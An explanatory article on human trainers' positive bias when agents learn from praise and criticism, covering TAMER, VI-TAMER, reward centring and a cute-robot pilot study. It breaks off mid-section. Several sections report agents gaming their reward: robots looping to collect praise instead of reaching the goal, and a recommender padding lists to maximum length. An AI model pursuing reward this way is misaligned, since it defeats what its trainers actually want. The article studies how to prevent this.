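# Correcting for a human trainer's positive bias when agents learn from feedback

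## Training an agent by praise and criticism, and why praise dominates

In learning from evaluative feedback, a person trains a computer program or robot, called an agent, by judging its behaviour. The trainer watches the agent act and signals how good its behaviour was with a key press, a spoken "yes" or "no", or a slider. In the simplest version, praise counts as +1 and criticism as −1, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more praise. The trainer has to recognise good behaviour but need not be able to produce it or program it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that became better at its task than the people who had trained it.

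The drawback of training an agent by praise and criticism is that the trainer's habits of judgement affect what the agent learns. Most people praise more than they criticise, and some keep praising an agent that is failing. Positive bias is the tendency to give more positive feedback than the agent's behaviour warrants, judged by the trainer's own goal. An agent that treats all feedback as accurate can then learn the wrong behaviour, or even avoid the goal it should reach. The harm depends on what the agent computes from the feedback, so the same excess praise can make one agent fail without affecting another.

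### States, actions and later reward

The terms used to describe training by feedback come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) asked people to train a simulated robot to find water on a grid of 30 cells. In this task, the robot's state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are moving up, down, left or right. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A policy may always choose the same action in a given state, or it may be stochastic and choose among the actions with set probabilities.

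An agent that looks ahead adds up the reward it expects from now on. The discount factor, written gamma (γ), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the later part of that sum counts:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.75, a reward of 1 that comes two steps later counts as 0.56. With γ = 1 it counts in full however far off it is, while γ = 0 counts only the reward for the next action, which researchers call myopic learning.

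It also matters whether the task is episodic or continuing. In both, the robot goes back to the start after reaching the water. In an episodic task, the episode ends at the water, so rewards the robot earns afterwards don't count towards the moves that led there. In a continuing task, those later rewards still count towards the earlier moves.

Usually a programmer writes the reward into the task, for example −1 for every step that fails to reach the water. Good and bad steps get the same number, so the agent needs many attempts to learn which steps brought it closer to the water. An attentive trainer instead looks ahead and praises or criticizes each step based on where it leads.

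### TAMER: predicting what the trainer would praise

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, based a learner called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") on that observation. It is the clearest example of an agent that learns from praise without correcting for the trainer's positive bias.

TAMER first works out which action a signal refers to, a problem called credit assignment. People take a moment to react. This hardly matters if the agent acts every few seconds, but if it acts several times a second, a key press could refer to any of the last few actions. TAMER therefore divides each signal among recent actions in proportion to how likely it is that the trainer was reacting to each one. In the grid task, where a step lasted about 0.8 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer responds to what happened between 0.15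 and 0.4 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. A key press 0.3 seconds into a move therefore gives 60% of its value to that move and 40% to the one before.

The divided signals become examples for a human reward model, which learns to predict the feedback the trainer would give for an action in a state. Each time feedback arrives, the program compares it with the model's prediction and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. Because the model uses features of the state and the action, it also predicts feedback for situations the trainer has never commented on.

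The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, whether or not the trainer is still there. It never adds up future reward, so it learns myopically, with γ = 0. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer has already weighed the action's long-term effects, so weighing them again would waste computation.

An agent needs a rule for steps when the trainer gives no feedback. The 2009 version of TAMER does not update its model at these steps, because the trainer may have looked away or may have left satisfied. In their 2014 grid experiments, Knox and Stone updated the model at every step and used a value of 0 when the trainer gave no feedback. Silence then counts as feedback midway between praise and criticism, and it pulls the model's predictions towards zero.

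To produce the behaviour the trainer wants, TAMER has to rank the actions correctly, even if its predictions of the trainer's feedback are inaccurate. That is, Ĥ(s, x) > Ĥ(s, y) exactly when H(s, x) > H(s, y), where H is the trainer's actual feedback, Ĥ is the model's prediction, s is a state, and x and y are two actions. A trainer who adds half a point to all feedback does not change this order.

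Surplus praise can still hurt TAMER earlier, while the agent is exploring. TAMER has no separate mechanism for exploration. Instead, Knox and Stone rely on the trainer to criticise an unwanted action until its predicted feedback drops below that of an alternative, which the agent then tries. Suppose the model starts by predicting 0 for every action, and the first action the agent tries is a poor one. If the trainer praises it even mildly, its prediction rises above 0 while those for the untried actions stay at 0, so the agent repeats it. Unless the model generalises favourable feedback for another action from a neighbouring state, only criticism will make the agent try something else.

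### How much more people praise

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal believed their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, was the first to report how untrained people use a reward signal. They had 18 people teach a video-game character named Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could turn to a shelf, a table or an oven and could pick up, put down and use objects. The kitchen had about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Trainers dragged the mouse up for a positive message and down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Sophie learned by Q-learning (with discount factor γ = 0.75), a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. All but one trainer succeeded.

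On average, 69.8% of a trainer's feedback was positive, or about 2.3 positive messages for each negative one. Researchers call this surplus "reward positivity". Thomaz and colleagues found that most trainers were already giving more praise than criticism in the first quarter of each session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Knox and Stone put the number at 16 of the 18 trainers. This early surplus counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation, that Sophie earned more praise as she improved.

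Knox and Stone also reanalyzed two of their own data sets. In one, 27 people had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. In the other, 19 people had trained agents on mountain car, a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They added up each trainer's positive and negative feedback separately. The positive total was larger for 45 of the 46 trainers, and the other, a mountain car trainer, gave equal amounts of each.

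Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear ten lines in a game, and many of those agents averaged less than one. These trainers still praised more than they criticised. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, a 2025 paper on cute robots, gives their share as 17%, which fits eight out of all 46 trainers; among those who taught Tetris, the share is 30%. It is hard, though not impossible, to explain their praise by the agents' good behaviour. A player who clears no lines may still place a fair number of pieces sensibly, and the trainers were judging single placements.

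The pattern also appears in spoken feedback, though less uniformly. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), the 14 trainers together gave clearly more positive than negative feedback, but the difference was statistically significant for only five of them individually. The bias may be weak or absent in the person training an agent, so a correction of fixed size will overshoot for some trainers.

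### Encouragement, guidance and criticism without effect

Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people treat the agent as a social being in need of encouragement, and may feel bad about criticising it. Their direct evidence came from interviews in which several trainers said they thought the agent would learn better from positive feedback. A follow-up experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal fits this account. According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012), they changed the game so that trainers could address a reward to Sophie directly as well as to the kitchen at large, and the amounts of positive and negative feedback evened out. This would happen if some of the praise had been meant for Sophie rather than for the last action, because trainers could now give that praise separately.

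Trainers may also use praise to hint at what the agent should do next. In the first study, they could click on an object to show that a message was about it. The instructions called all messages feedback, but 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. There was no achievement to praise, so the reward only makes sense as a suggestion to pick the object up. The learning algorithm could not interpret it that way and treated it as an ordinary reward.

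The behaviour is therefore well documented. It is less clear whether it explains the surplus of praise, because people also use criticism to prevent actions. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the examples of a child and a dog who are sharply rebuked for what they seem about to do, before they have done anything wrong. Such guidance would increase the amount of criticism.

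Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that trainers give up on criticism because it seems to do nothing. A Q-learning agent does not visibly react to a negative message, so a trainer could easily conclude that the agent is ignoring it. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, tested a remedy with 97 people who played the game online. In one version, criticism made Sophie reverse its last action where possible, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. Failed attempts during training fell from an average of 6.94 to 4.37, and failures before the first success from 6.4 to 3.87. Because these figures measure how well Sophie learned rather than how often people criticised, they support the remedy more than the explanation.

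### Three things that "positive bias" can mean

A trainer whose feedback is mostly positive may be doing any of several things, and they call for different corrections.

The trainer's bias may be an offset, a positive constant added to the feedback for every action. A right action would then still score higher than a wrong one, by the same margin as without the bias.

False praise is positive feedback for an action that is wrong by the trainer's own goal. It shrinks the margin between the feedback for right and wrong actions, because both often get the same response.

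In another case, the trainer praises correct actions and stays silent about wrong ones. Every signal the agent receives is then positive, but none is mistaken.

Suppose an unbiased trainer gives +1 for every right action and −1 for every wrong one. The three habits would change the average feedback as follows.

| Trainer's habit | Right action | Wrong action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | +1 | −1 | 2 |
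| Offset of 0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| False praise for 60% of wrong actions | +1 | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| Silence in place of criticism | +1 | no signal | 1, if silence counts as 0 |

A positive offset in the trainer's feedback is easy to remove if its size is known, and a myopic learner that has tried all the actions can ignore it. The offset is dangerous for an agent that looks far ahead, because small surpluses add up. A loop of behaviour that receives a little praise each time round (a positive circuit) can eventually yield a higher total reward than reaching the goal.

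Subtracting from the rewards cannot correct false praise, because the trainer is praising the wrong actions. When a trainer stays silent instead of criticizing, a learner can infer the missing criticism only if it treats silence as evidence. The 2009 version of TAMER ignores this evidence because it skips steps without feedback. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) stopped treating feedback as a numerical reward for this kind of reason, since what a signal or its absence means depends on the trainer's strategy.

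### Praise rates and an example trainer

Two probabilities describe a trainer better than the overall share of praise does. Among actions that get feedback, let a be the probability that the trainer praises a right action, and b the probability that the trainer praises a wrong one. The example throughout is an imaginary trainer with a = 0.95 and b = 0.60, who rarely criticises right actions and praises more than half of the wrong ones.

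The share of praise depends on these rates and also on how good the agent is. If a fraction q of the actions that get feedback are right, then

share of praise = qa + (1 − q)b.

For a flawless trainer, with a = 1 and b = 0, the share of praise is q. Such a trainer would reach the 69.8% seen in Sophie's Kitchen if the agent was right 69.8% of the time, but the example trainer would reach it with an agent that was right only 28% of the time. A high share of praise is therefore not enough to show bias, because a good agent can earn it. The first quarter of Sophie's training and the eight very poor Tetris players are stronger evidence of bias than the overall percentage.

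Neither of them yields a value for b, however, because estimating b requires knowing which actions were right. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the surplus of praise "asymmetry bias" and proposes estimating it by comparing a person's feedback with a reference set of correctly labelled behaviour, then applying the estimate to new feedback. This works where such labels exist, but often they do not, which is why a trainer is used.

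Fixed rates are also a simplification, because a real trainer's a and b would change as the agent improved. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people tended to praise a virtual dog's action if the dog had behaved badly before, and to criticise the same action if the dog had behaved well.

With the rates held fixed, the example trainer's average feedback is 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90 for a right action and 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 for a wrong one. A trainer who scored right actions +0.35 and wrong ones −0.35, then added an offset of 0.55, would give the same averages. In general, the hidden offset is a + b − 1, and the useful part of the signal is +(a − b) for a right action and −(a − b) for a wrong one. False praise therefore adds an offset as well as weakening the signal. A TAMER agent that had sampled both actions many times would learn to prefer the right one, at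 +0.90 against +0.20. An agent that began with the wrong action would tend to keep choosing it, because its prediction for that action would, on average, climb towards +0.20, above the 0 for the action it had not tried.

The same two numbers determine how informative a single signal is. Suppose an agent considers an action equally likely to be right or wrong. Praise from the example trainer multiplies the odds that the action is right by a/b = 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the probability from 50% to 61%. Criticism multiplies the odds by (1 − a)/(1 − b) = 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, which lowers the probability from 50% to 11%. It therefore takes between four and five pieces of praise to offset one piece of criticism. This trainer mostly gives praise, but the rare criticism is far more informative, and a learner that counts praise as +1 and criticism as −1 gives them equal weight.

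As b approaches a, both factors approach 1. When the rates are equal, praise and criticism carry no information about which action is right, so more feedback from that trainer won't help. If b were larger than a, the feedback would be informative again, but the learner would have to treat praise as evidence against an action and criticism as evidence for it.

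## Knox and Stone's experiments: how surplus praise makes an agent avoid its goal

Before anyone had shown that surplus praise could do harm, researchers were already avoiding much of that harm by discounting future reward heavily. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone compared the discount factors that earlier projects had used when humans trained the agent. The discount factor is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward, but these projects had mostly used 0.7, 0.75 or 0.9, and TAMER used 0. One project had used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 0.13 of its value.

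Knox and Stone suggested that the reason was surplus praise, which can lead a far-sighted agent to avoid the goal.

### How a loop becomes worth more than the goal

In Knox and Stone's grid task, the shortest route to the water takes 19 moves. The robot can also walk in circles, step back and forth between two cells, or push against a wall and stay where it is. In an episodic task with γ = 1, a loop that earns net praise (a positive circuit) has infinite value because the robot can repeat it forever. Reaching the water ends the praise, so no finite reward there could make up the difference.

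An offset in the trainer's feedback can create positive circuits. Suppose the trainer adds c to the feedback for every move. With γ below 1, the additions over T moves are worth

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

In a continuing task the moves never stop, so γᵀ shrinks to 0 and the additions total c/(1 − γ), whatever the robot does. Every value rises by that amount, so the best choice in each cell stays the same. In an episodic task, T is the number of moves before the episode ends. A positive c then adds more to a slow route than to a fast one, and most to a route that never reaches the goal, which in effect penalizes the robot for finishing.

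The size of this penalty depends on the discount factor. Suppose each move on the direct route earns 1 and each move on a loop earns 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 0.5/0.01 = 50 and the direct route is worth (1 − 0.99¹⁹)/0.01, or about 17.4, so the robot loops. With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth 5 and the direct route about 8.6, so the robot goes to the water.

The robot will reach the water only if it doesn't meet an equally good loop on the way. As it gets closer to the water, less praise remains on the route. With γ = 0.9 and six moves to go, the rest of the route is worth about 4.7, which is less than a loop worth 5. If there were such a loop right next to the water, the robot would take the last step only if γ were below 0.5. The trainer could counteract this with a burst of praise at the water, but Knox and Stone doubted that trainers would reliably give enough.

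The example trainer, who praises 95% of right actions and 60% of wrong ones, creates positive circuits throughout the grid. The table shows the value of three kinds of behaviour when this trainer responds to every move and γ = 0.99.

| Robot's behaviour | Average feedback per move | Value in the episodic task | Value in the continuing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the water | +0.90 | 15.6 | 90 |
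| Back and forth between two cells | +0.55 | 55 | 55 |
| Pushing against a wall | +0.20 | 20 | 20 |

In the episodic task, even pushing against a wall forever is worth more than reaching the water. In the continuing task, the robot goes on earning +0.90 per move after reaching the water. A loop that avoids the water earns at most +0.55 per move, because the robot has to undo every move towards the water with a move away from it to get back to where it began. A myopic robot avoids the problem because it only compares +0.90 with +0.20.

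### VI-TAMER: planning with the trainer's feedback

To test this argument, Knox and Stone needed an agent that was good at maximising reward. Otherwise, a robot that failed to reach the water might simply have learned badly. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, combines TAMER's human reward model with value iteration, a standard planning method. They introduced it in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*.

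While TAMER updates its predictions Ĥ(s, x) from the trainer's key presses, value iteration estimates how much reward the robot can expect from each cell onwards. It goes through the cells one by one and replaces each cell's value V(s) as follows:

V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions x, of Ĥ(s, x) + γV(s′).

Here s′ is the cell that action x leads to. VI-TAMER has a map of the grid, so it can look up s′. All values start at 0. The robot then chooses the action with the largest sum.

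In the episodic version, VI-TAMER counts no future value after the move into the water. In the continuing version, it treats that move as a move to the start cell, so it counts the value of that cell.

VI-TAMER updates all 30 cells every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times per move. When the trainer's feedback changes the reward model, the robot's behaviour adjusts within a few moves. Knox and Stone could therefore attribute differences between groups to the discount factor or the type of task.

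### When reaching the goal ends the episode

Knox and Stone first tested the argument with feedback from the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on mountain car. They built a reward model from each trainer's first 20 episodes and left it unchanged while a new agent learned from its predictions for 4,000 episodes. The new agent used a version of Sarsa(λ), a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates its estimates from the steps the agent actually takes. They repeated the procedure with 15 discount factors between 0 and 1, and ended any episode that reached 400 steps.

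With γ = 1, the car never reached the top within 400 steps under any of the 19 reward models, which was the worst possible final performance. With γ = 0.99, 18 of the models had the same result. For every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode with γ = 1 than with γ = 0, so the agents had learned from the feedback. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with γ = 1, and each was repeating roughly the same circuit.

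However, the 19 trainers had been teaching a myopic agent and might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead. In the grid experiment, people therefore trained VI-TAMER live, with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Knox and Stone recruited them online and had 42 usable sessions, seven to ten for each discount factor. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

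Training succeeded less often at higher discount factors. Robots with γ = 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than robots with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups this small.

The trainers' feedback suggests that positive circuits caused the failures. At each discount factor, the trainers whose robots never reached the water had all given a higher ratio of praise to criticism than those whose robots did. One would normally expect the opposite, since a failing robot gives its trainer less to praise. The highest ratio that allowed success also fell as the discount factor rose.

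Some trainers seem to have noticed that praise wasn't working. With γ = 0, all trainers gave more praise than criticism, but with γ = 0.99 or 1, most gave more criticism than praise. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. People can adapt to the algorithm, but many did not adapt enough.

Because the grid is small, Knox and Stone could check each reward model for positive loops, meaning loops whose rewards add up to more than zero. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83%. (A preview in the same article gives 86.6%, and the paper that introduced VI-TAMER gives 66.7%, which is also the share of trainers who gave mostly praise.) Half of the trainers who gave mostly criticism still created a positive loop. Every trainer who avoided one gave less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of criticism. Giving more criticism than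 praise overall isn't enough to prevent a positive loop, because the robot needs only one loop where praise outweighs criticism.

### Treating the task as continuing

Knox and Stone then repeated the grid experiment as a continuing task. They gave the trainers the same instructions and the same two keys, and collected 107 usable sessions.

The robots now did about equally well with all discount factors below 1, and those with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Robots with γ = 1 did somewhat worse, as expected in a task where the undiscounted sum of rewards does not converge. The link between praise and failure also disappeared. With discount factors up to 0.9, robots that received relatively more praise were more successful. According to Knox and Stone, the group with γ = 0.99 was the first known case of an agent successfully learning from live human feedback while giving later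 reward a lot of weight.

Myopic robots had also done well, so Knox and Stone looked for a task that only a far-sighted robot could do. They took the robots that had reached the water five times in training and started each one from ten different cells that were not on the shortest route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the water from all ten cells within 100 moves. Robots with lower discount factors did so less often. Robots with different discount factors may have visited these cells more or less often in training, which could explain part of the difference.

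In another test, Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route two cells below the water. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found a way round, compared with one of 14 with γ = 0.9, one of 12 with γ = 1, and none with γ below 0.9. A myopic robot has learned which move the trainer likes in each cell, so when that move is blocked, it has no estimate of what the other moves lead to. A robot that plans ahead can find another route to the water, as long as the trainer's feedback made the water worth reaching. The other ten robots with γ = 0.99 evidently failed because the feedback had not done this, or not by enough.

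### What the two remedies cost

Myopic learning and treating the task as continuing both prevent the trainer's positive bias from penalising success. Myopic learning is simpler because the agent needs neither a map nor a planning algorithm, but the trainer has to judge the agent's behaviour step by step and cannot just teach it what the goal is. The agent may also be unable to find another route when a familiar one closes.

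Treating the task as continuing avoids these drawbacks, but it worked well only because VI-TAMER could keep the values of all 30 cells up to date. The program performed about 4,800 updates for each move the robot made. Most realistic tasks have far too many states for this, so many reinforcement learning algorithms update states near the agent more often than distant ones, a tendency Knox and Stone call local bias.

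To see what local bias does, Knox and Stone built a variant called aVI-TAMER, which plans by simulating sequences of 40 moves from the robot's current cell and updates only the states along them. In the continuing task with γ = 0.99, robots using aVI-TAMER took a median of 250 moves to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Significantly fewer of them completed the task ten times.

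The offset is again the likely cause. It adds c/(1 − γ) to every true value in a continuing task, but the agent has to learn it separately for each state. With the example trainer and γ = 0.99, the offset of 0.55 adds 55 to every value. The cells around the robot receive many updates, so their values rise towards the true ones, while distant cells keep their initial value of 0. Familiar cells then have much higher learned values than unfamiliar ones, and the robot keeps returning to them. The robot rarely gets near the water, so the trainer has little chance to praise the moves that lead there. Knox and Stone's maps of the learned values fit this explanation, since many cells far from the robot's path had never been updated.

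The continuing version still helped, though local bias may have reduced the benefit. When Knox and Stone reran the mountain car experiment as a continuing task, the car did better than in the episodic version at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards. At 0.99, it took about 153 fewer steps per episode. It still did best at 0.7 and poorly above 0.9. Knox and Stone therefore recommended myopic learning for practical applications and left far-sighted learning in continuing tasks to research.

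Their last experiment added a pit that sent the robot back to the start and was closer to the start than the water was. With VI-TAMER and γ = 0.99, robots succeeded far more often in the continuing version than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001 for reaching the water ten times). In the episodic version, aVI-TAMER did better than VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect that aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, was less likely to find the positive circuits that lead an agent to avoid the goal.

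The continuing version has another drawback when a task can go badly wrong, because a failure no longer ends the agent's chance to earn reward. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated robots to walk, with a penalty of 10 points for each fall. With one widely used algorithm, a humanoid robot trained in the continuing version earned more reward per step than one trained in the episodic version (8.0 against 6.2), but it also fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 times. However, in a follow-up with the same robot and algorithm, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 points reduced the falls from 215 to 2, with almost no loss of other reward.

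The time an agent takes to recover from a failure also matters. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a small racing car that backed away from the wall after each collision and drove on. When their learner treated this recovery as instantaneous, every test run ended in a collision. The car learned better when longer recoveries reduced the weight of later rewards. The jump from the pit to the start in Knox and Stone's grid also takes no time, so only the trainer's criticism discourages the robot from falling in.

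### Subtracting the average reward

Knox and Stone suggested, but did not test, a change that might reduce the harm from local bias. A designer could start the reward model at an estimate of the trainer's average feedback instead of at 0, so that an unfamiliar action would look about as good as a typical familiar one. They warned against starting it much higher, because the robot would try everything, including actions the trainer had already criticised, and would seem unable to learn.

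A later method achieves something similar by shifting the rewards. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, keep a running estimate r̄ of the average reward and subtract it from every reward before the agent learns from it. In the simplest version, the estimate changes after each reward r:

r̄ ← r̄ + β(r − r̄),

where β is a small number that sets how quickly the estimate follows new rewards. The agent then learns from r − r̄. As the average of the centred rewards is close to 0, an unfamiliar state with a starting value of 0 no longer looks worse than average.

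The effect on the agent's estimates can be large. Naik and colleagues describe a cycle of three states, A, B and C, in which the move from A to B earns 3 and the other moves earn nothing. The average reward is 1. With γ = 0.99, A is worth 101.01 and B 98.99, so a 2% error in either estimate could hide the difference. With centred rewards, they are worth 1.01 and −1.01. The difference is the same, but the agent no longer has to learn the extra 100 in each state's value.

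A simple running average reflects what the agent is doing during training. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, explore with one policy while estimating the value of another, which may earn a different average reward. For these, Naik and colleagues adjust r̄ with the same prediction error that updates the values:

δ = r − r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s).

If rewards keep turning out better than predicted, both r̄ and V(s) rise. The estimate r̄ does not have to be exact, because an error of k shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), which does not change which action is best in a continuing task.

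In one experiment, Naik and colleagues had an agent decide which jobs to admit to a set of busy servers, and added a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards. The choice of constant greatly changed how ordinary Q-learning learned, but had little effect on Q-learning with centring. Wan and colleagues extended the test to four algorithms on 15 continuing robot-control tasks, and added 100 to every reward. With the added 100, three of the four algorithms did worse on the walking humanoid than a robot that moved at random, and centring removed the harm.

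These results show that an offset can ruin learning even where, in theory, it should not affect the agent's choices. But they overstate the danger from a human trainer. The humanoid normally earns about 8 points per step, and the added constant was more than ten times that. The example trainer's offset of 0.55 is only about one and a half times the useful part of the signal (0.35).

Centring suits human feedback mainly because a running average adapts to each trainer, and to changes during a session, without anyone having to measure the bias beforehand. Like any subtraction, it doesn't restore the gap between average feedback for right and wrong actions, which false praise narrows. For the example trainer, that gap is 0.70 both before and after centring.

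*Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) warns that the version of centring based on prediction errors can become unstable as neural networks get deeper, depending on how the program calculates those errors. None of these studies of centring used live human trainers. Centring could plausibly have prevented aVI-TAMER's failure, but that still needs to be tested.

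### Why subtraction can change an episodic task

In a continuing task, adding or subtracting a constant reward at every step doesn't change the best policy, because it shifts every value by the same amount. In an episodic task, subtracting a constant m lowers the value of a route of length T by m(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). This amount depends on the route's length, so the best policy can change.

Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which every move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The best policy is to get there as quickly as possible. But subtracting the average reward, which is also −1, turns every reward into 0. All policies are then equally good, so the agent has no reason to go to the goal. They therefore do not recommend centring for episodic tasks. They suggest that the nearest equivalent for these tasks is the baseline used in policy-gradient learning, which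 can differ from state to state.

When a trainer praises too much, the average feedback is positive, so subtracting it adds a constant penalty to every move. This may be what an episodic task needs. Subtracting 0.55 from the example trainer's feedback removes the positive circuits. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth is then worth about 0, while the direct route to the water is worth 6.1.

A running average would not necessarily start at the right amount. If the robot is stuck against a wall, its average feedback is only +0.20, and after subtracting that, going back and forth still earns +0.35 per move. Once the robot starts going back and forth, the average rises towards 0.55 and the net reward for each move falls towards zero. In this simple case the correction would eventually work, but only because the robot moves on to the loop, where feedback is higher.

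The same problem has appeared in an experiment with recommendation software. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a program to make a series of suggestions leading users from films or products they already like to a chosen target. A simulated user supplied the rewards, and the program decided when to stop. Each additional suggestion earned a positive reward on average, so the program soon produced nearly identical lists of the maximum length for every user.

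Hou and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the average reward per suggestion, so that making the list longer did not by itself increase the total reward. They estimated the average early in training and then kept it fixed, so that it would not drift as the program improved. In a test on film ratings, leaving out the subtraction raised users' predicted acceptance of the suggestions from 0.85 to 0.97, but reduced the gain in their interest in the target, which was the program's actual task, from 2.85 to 1.24.

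Centring alone was less successful in the racing car experiments. Honda and colleagues tried it in a learner that treated each collision as the end of an episode. On one simulated track, the share of test runs with a collision fell from 70% to 23%, but the car drove at only 0.59 metres per second, with a speed limit of 3, and its average total reward fell from 52.9 to 18.2. When they also let the task continue after collisions, the total rose to 139.7 and only 3% of runs ended in a collision. Continuing without centring gave 47.4, so the car needed both changes.

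Subtracting a little from the feedback can remove positive circuits, but a designer might go further and make all feedback negative. Every loop would then lower the robot's total reward, and the quickest way to stop the losses would be to reach the water. This works in a task that can end only at the goal. Some trainers in the episodic grid experiment came close to all-negative feedback by relying on criticism.

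Knox and Stone reject all-negative feedback as a general solution because it assumes that every way of ending the task is a success. Suppose a pit five moves from the start also ends the episode, and the designer subtracts 2 from the example trainer's feedback. Praise now counts as −1 and criticism as −3. With γ = 0.99, the 19 moves to the water are worth −19.1 and the five moves to the pit −8.8, so the robot heads for the pit, even though the trainer criticises moves towards the pit far more often than moves towards the water. All-negative feedback takes away the trainer's power to decide which endings are good, which Knox and Stone wanted trainers to keep.

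## Stochastic TAMER: turning some praise into criticism at random

Making all feedback negative overrides the trainer even when the praise is accurate. A milder correction would turn some praise into criticism only when there is too much false praise. Jessica Eggers, Angela Dai and Matthew Gombolay tried this in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, a 2025 pilot study. They called their algorithm Stochastic TAMER because it adds a random step to TAMER, the learner that always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

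Researchers developed Stochastic TAMER because they suspected that cute robots make the trainer's positive bias worse. Many companies now sell robots with cute faces, and people might praise such a robot more, however badly it performs.

### Whether a cute face attracts more praise

Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in a target area. A tablet on the robot displayed one of two faces. The cute face had a big forehead and large eyes halfway down, like a human infant's. The control face had smaller eyes placed higher. Each participant saw two successes and two failures with each face. While a clip played, participants pressed one key for praise and another for criticism.

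Participants rated the cute face 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the control face 2.79, a statistically significant difference. On average, they gave 2.65 pieces of praise for each piece of criticism with the cute face and 1.71 with the control face. These ratios varied a lot between people, with standard deviations of 2.26 and 1.23. The difference between the faces was not significant even in a one-tailed test (p = 0.061), which only checks for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.12.

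Eggers and colleagues acknowledge in their results that they cannot confidently say cuteness increased the share of praise. The data do not support the stronger claim in their conclusion that cuteness "does have a statistical impact".

The order in which people saw the faces may also have mattered. Participants rated the first robot higher overall than the second (3.86 against 3.35). People who saw the cute face second rated it cuter than those who saw it first (4.29 against 3.71), while people who saw the control face second rated it less cute than those who saw it first (2.43 against 3.14). Eggers and colleagues suggest that people used the first face as a baseline for the second. But the same cuteness ratings would result if the seven people who started with the control face gave higher ratings to everything. In both groups, the cute face scored a little over one point higher than the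 control, so order doesn't explain the difference in perceived cuteness. Order could still have affected the feedback, which the study doesn't break down by order.

The robot's gripper also stopped working on the second day and worked again only for the last three participants. People who saw the broken gripper liked the robot less, but Eggers and colleagues report that their feedback followed a similar pattern to that of the other participants.

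The use of recordings is probably a smaller concern. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had 27 people knowingly train a Tetris agent, while another 30 believed they were only critiquing a recording. This belief made little difference to how often people gave feedback or how well the agents learned. In the cute robot study, many participants encouraged both robots anyway, saying, for example, that the robot "is trying his best".

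Even if cuteness does attract more praise, the two ratios combine successful and failed clips, so they cannot show whether the extra praise does harm. Extra praise would make the feedback more informative if it went to right actions and less informative if it went to wrong ones. The example trainer, who praises 95% of right actions and 60% of wrong ones, would give about 3.4 pieces of praise per piece of criticism if half of the judged actions were right. The average participant's ratio was lower than that, even with the cute face.

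Other research makes an effect of cuteness plausible. *The 'Aww' Factor* (Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys about all 251 robots in a database, in which cuter robots evoked more positive emotions and a stronger wish to take care of them. But an appealing manner does not necessarily make people lenient. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 young men made decisions with a humanoid robot that sometimes interrupted them or gave illogical advice. These errors reduced trust whether the robot gestured and nodded or stayed still. Neither study measured praise during teaching. The researchers who developed the learning algorithm SABL had earlier compared feedback for agents of different appearance, but the specific effect of a cute face remains uncertain.

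### How the algorithm changes feedback

Stochastic TAMER checks the trainer's feedback against an environmental reward that a programmer has written into the task, so it does not require information about whether the trainer finds the robot cute.

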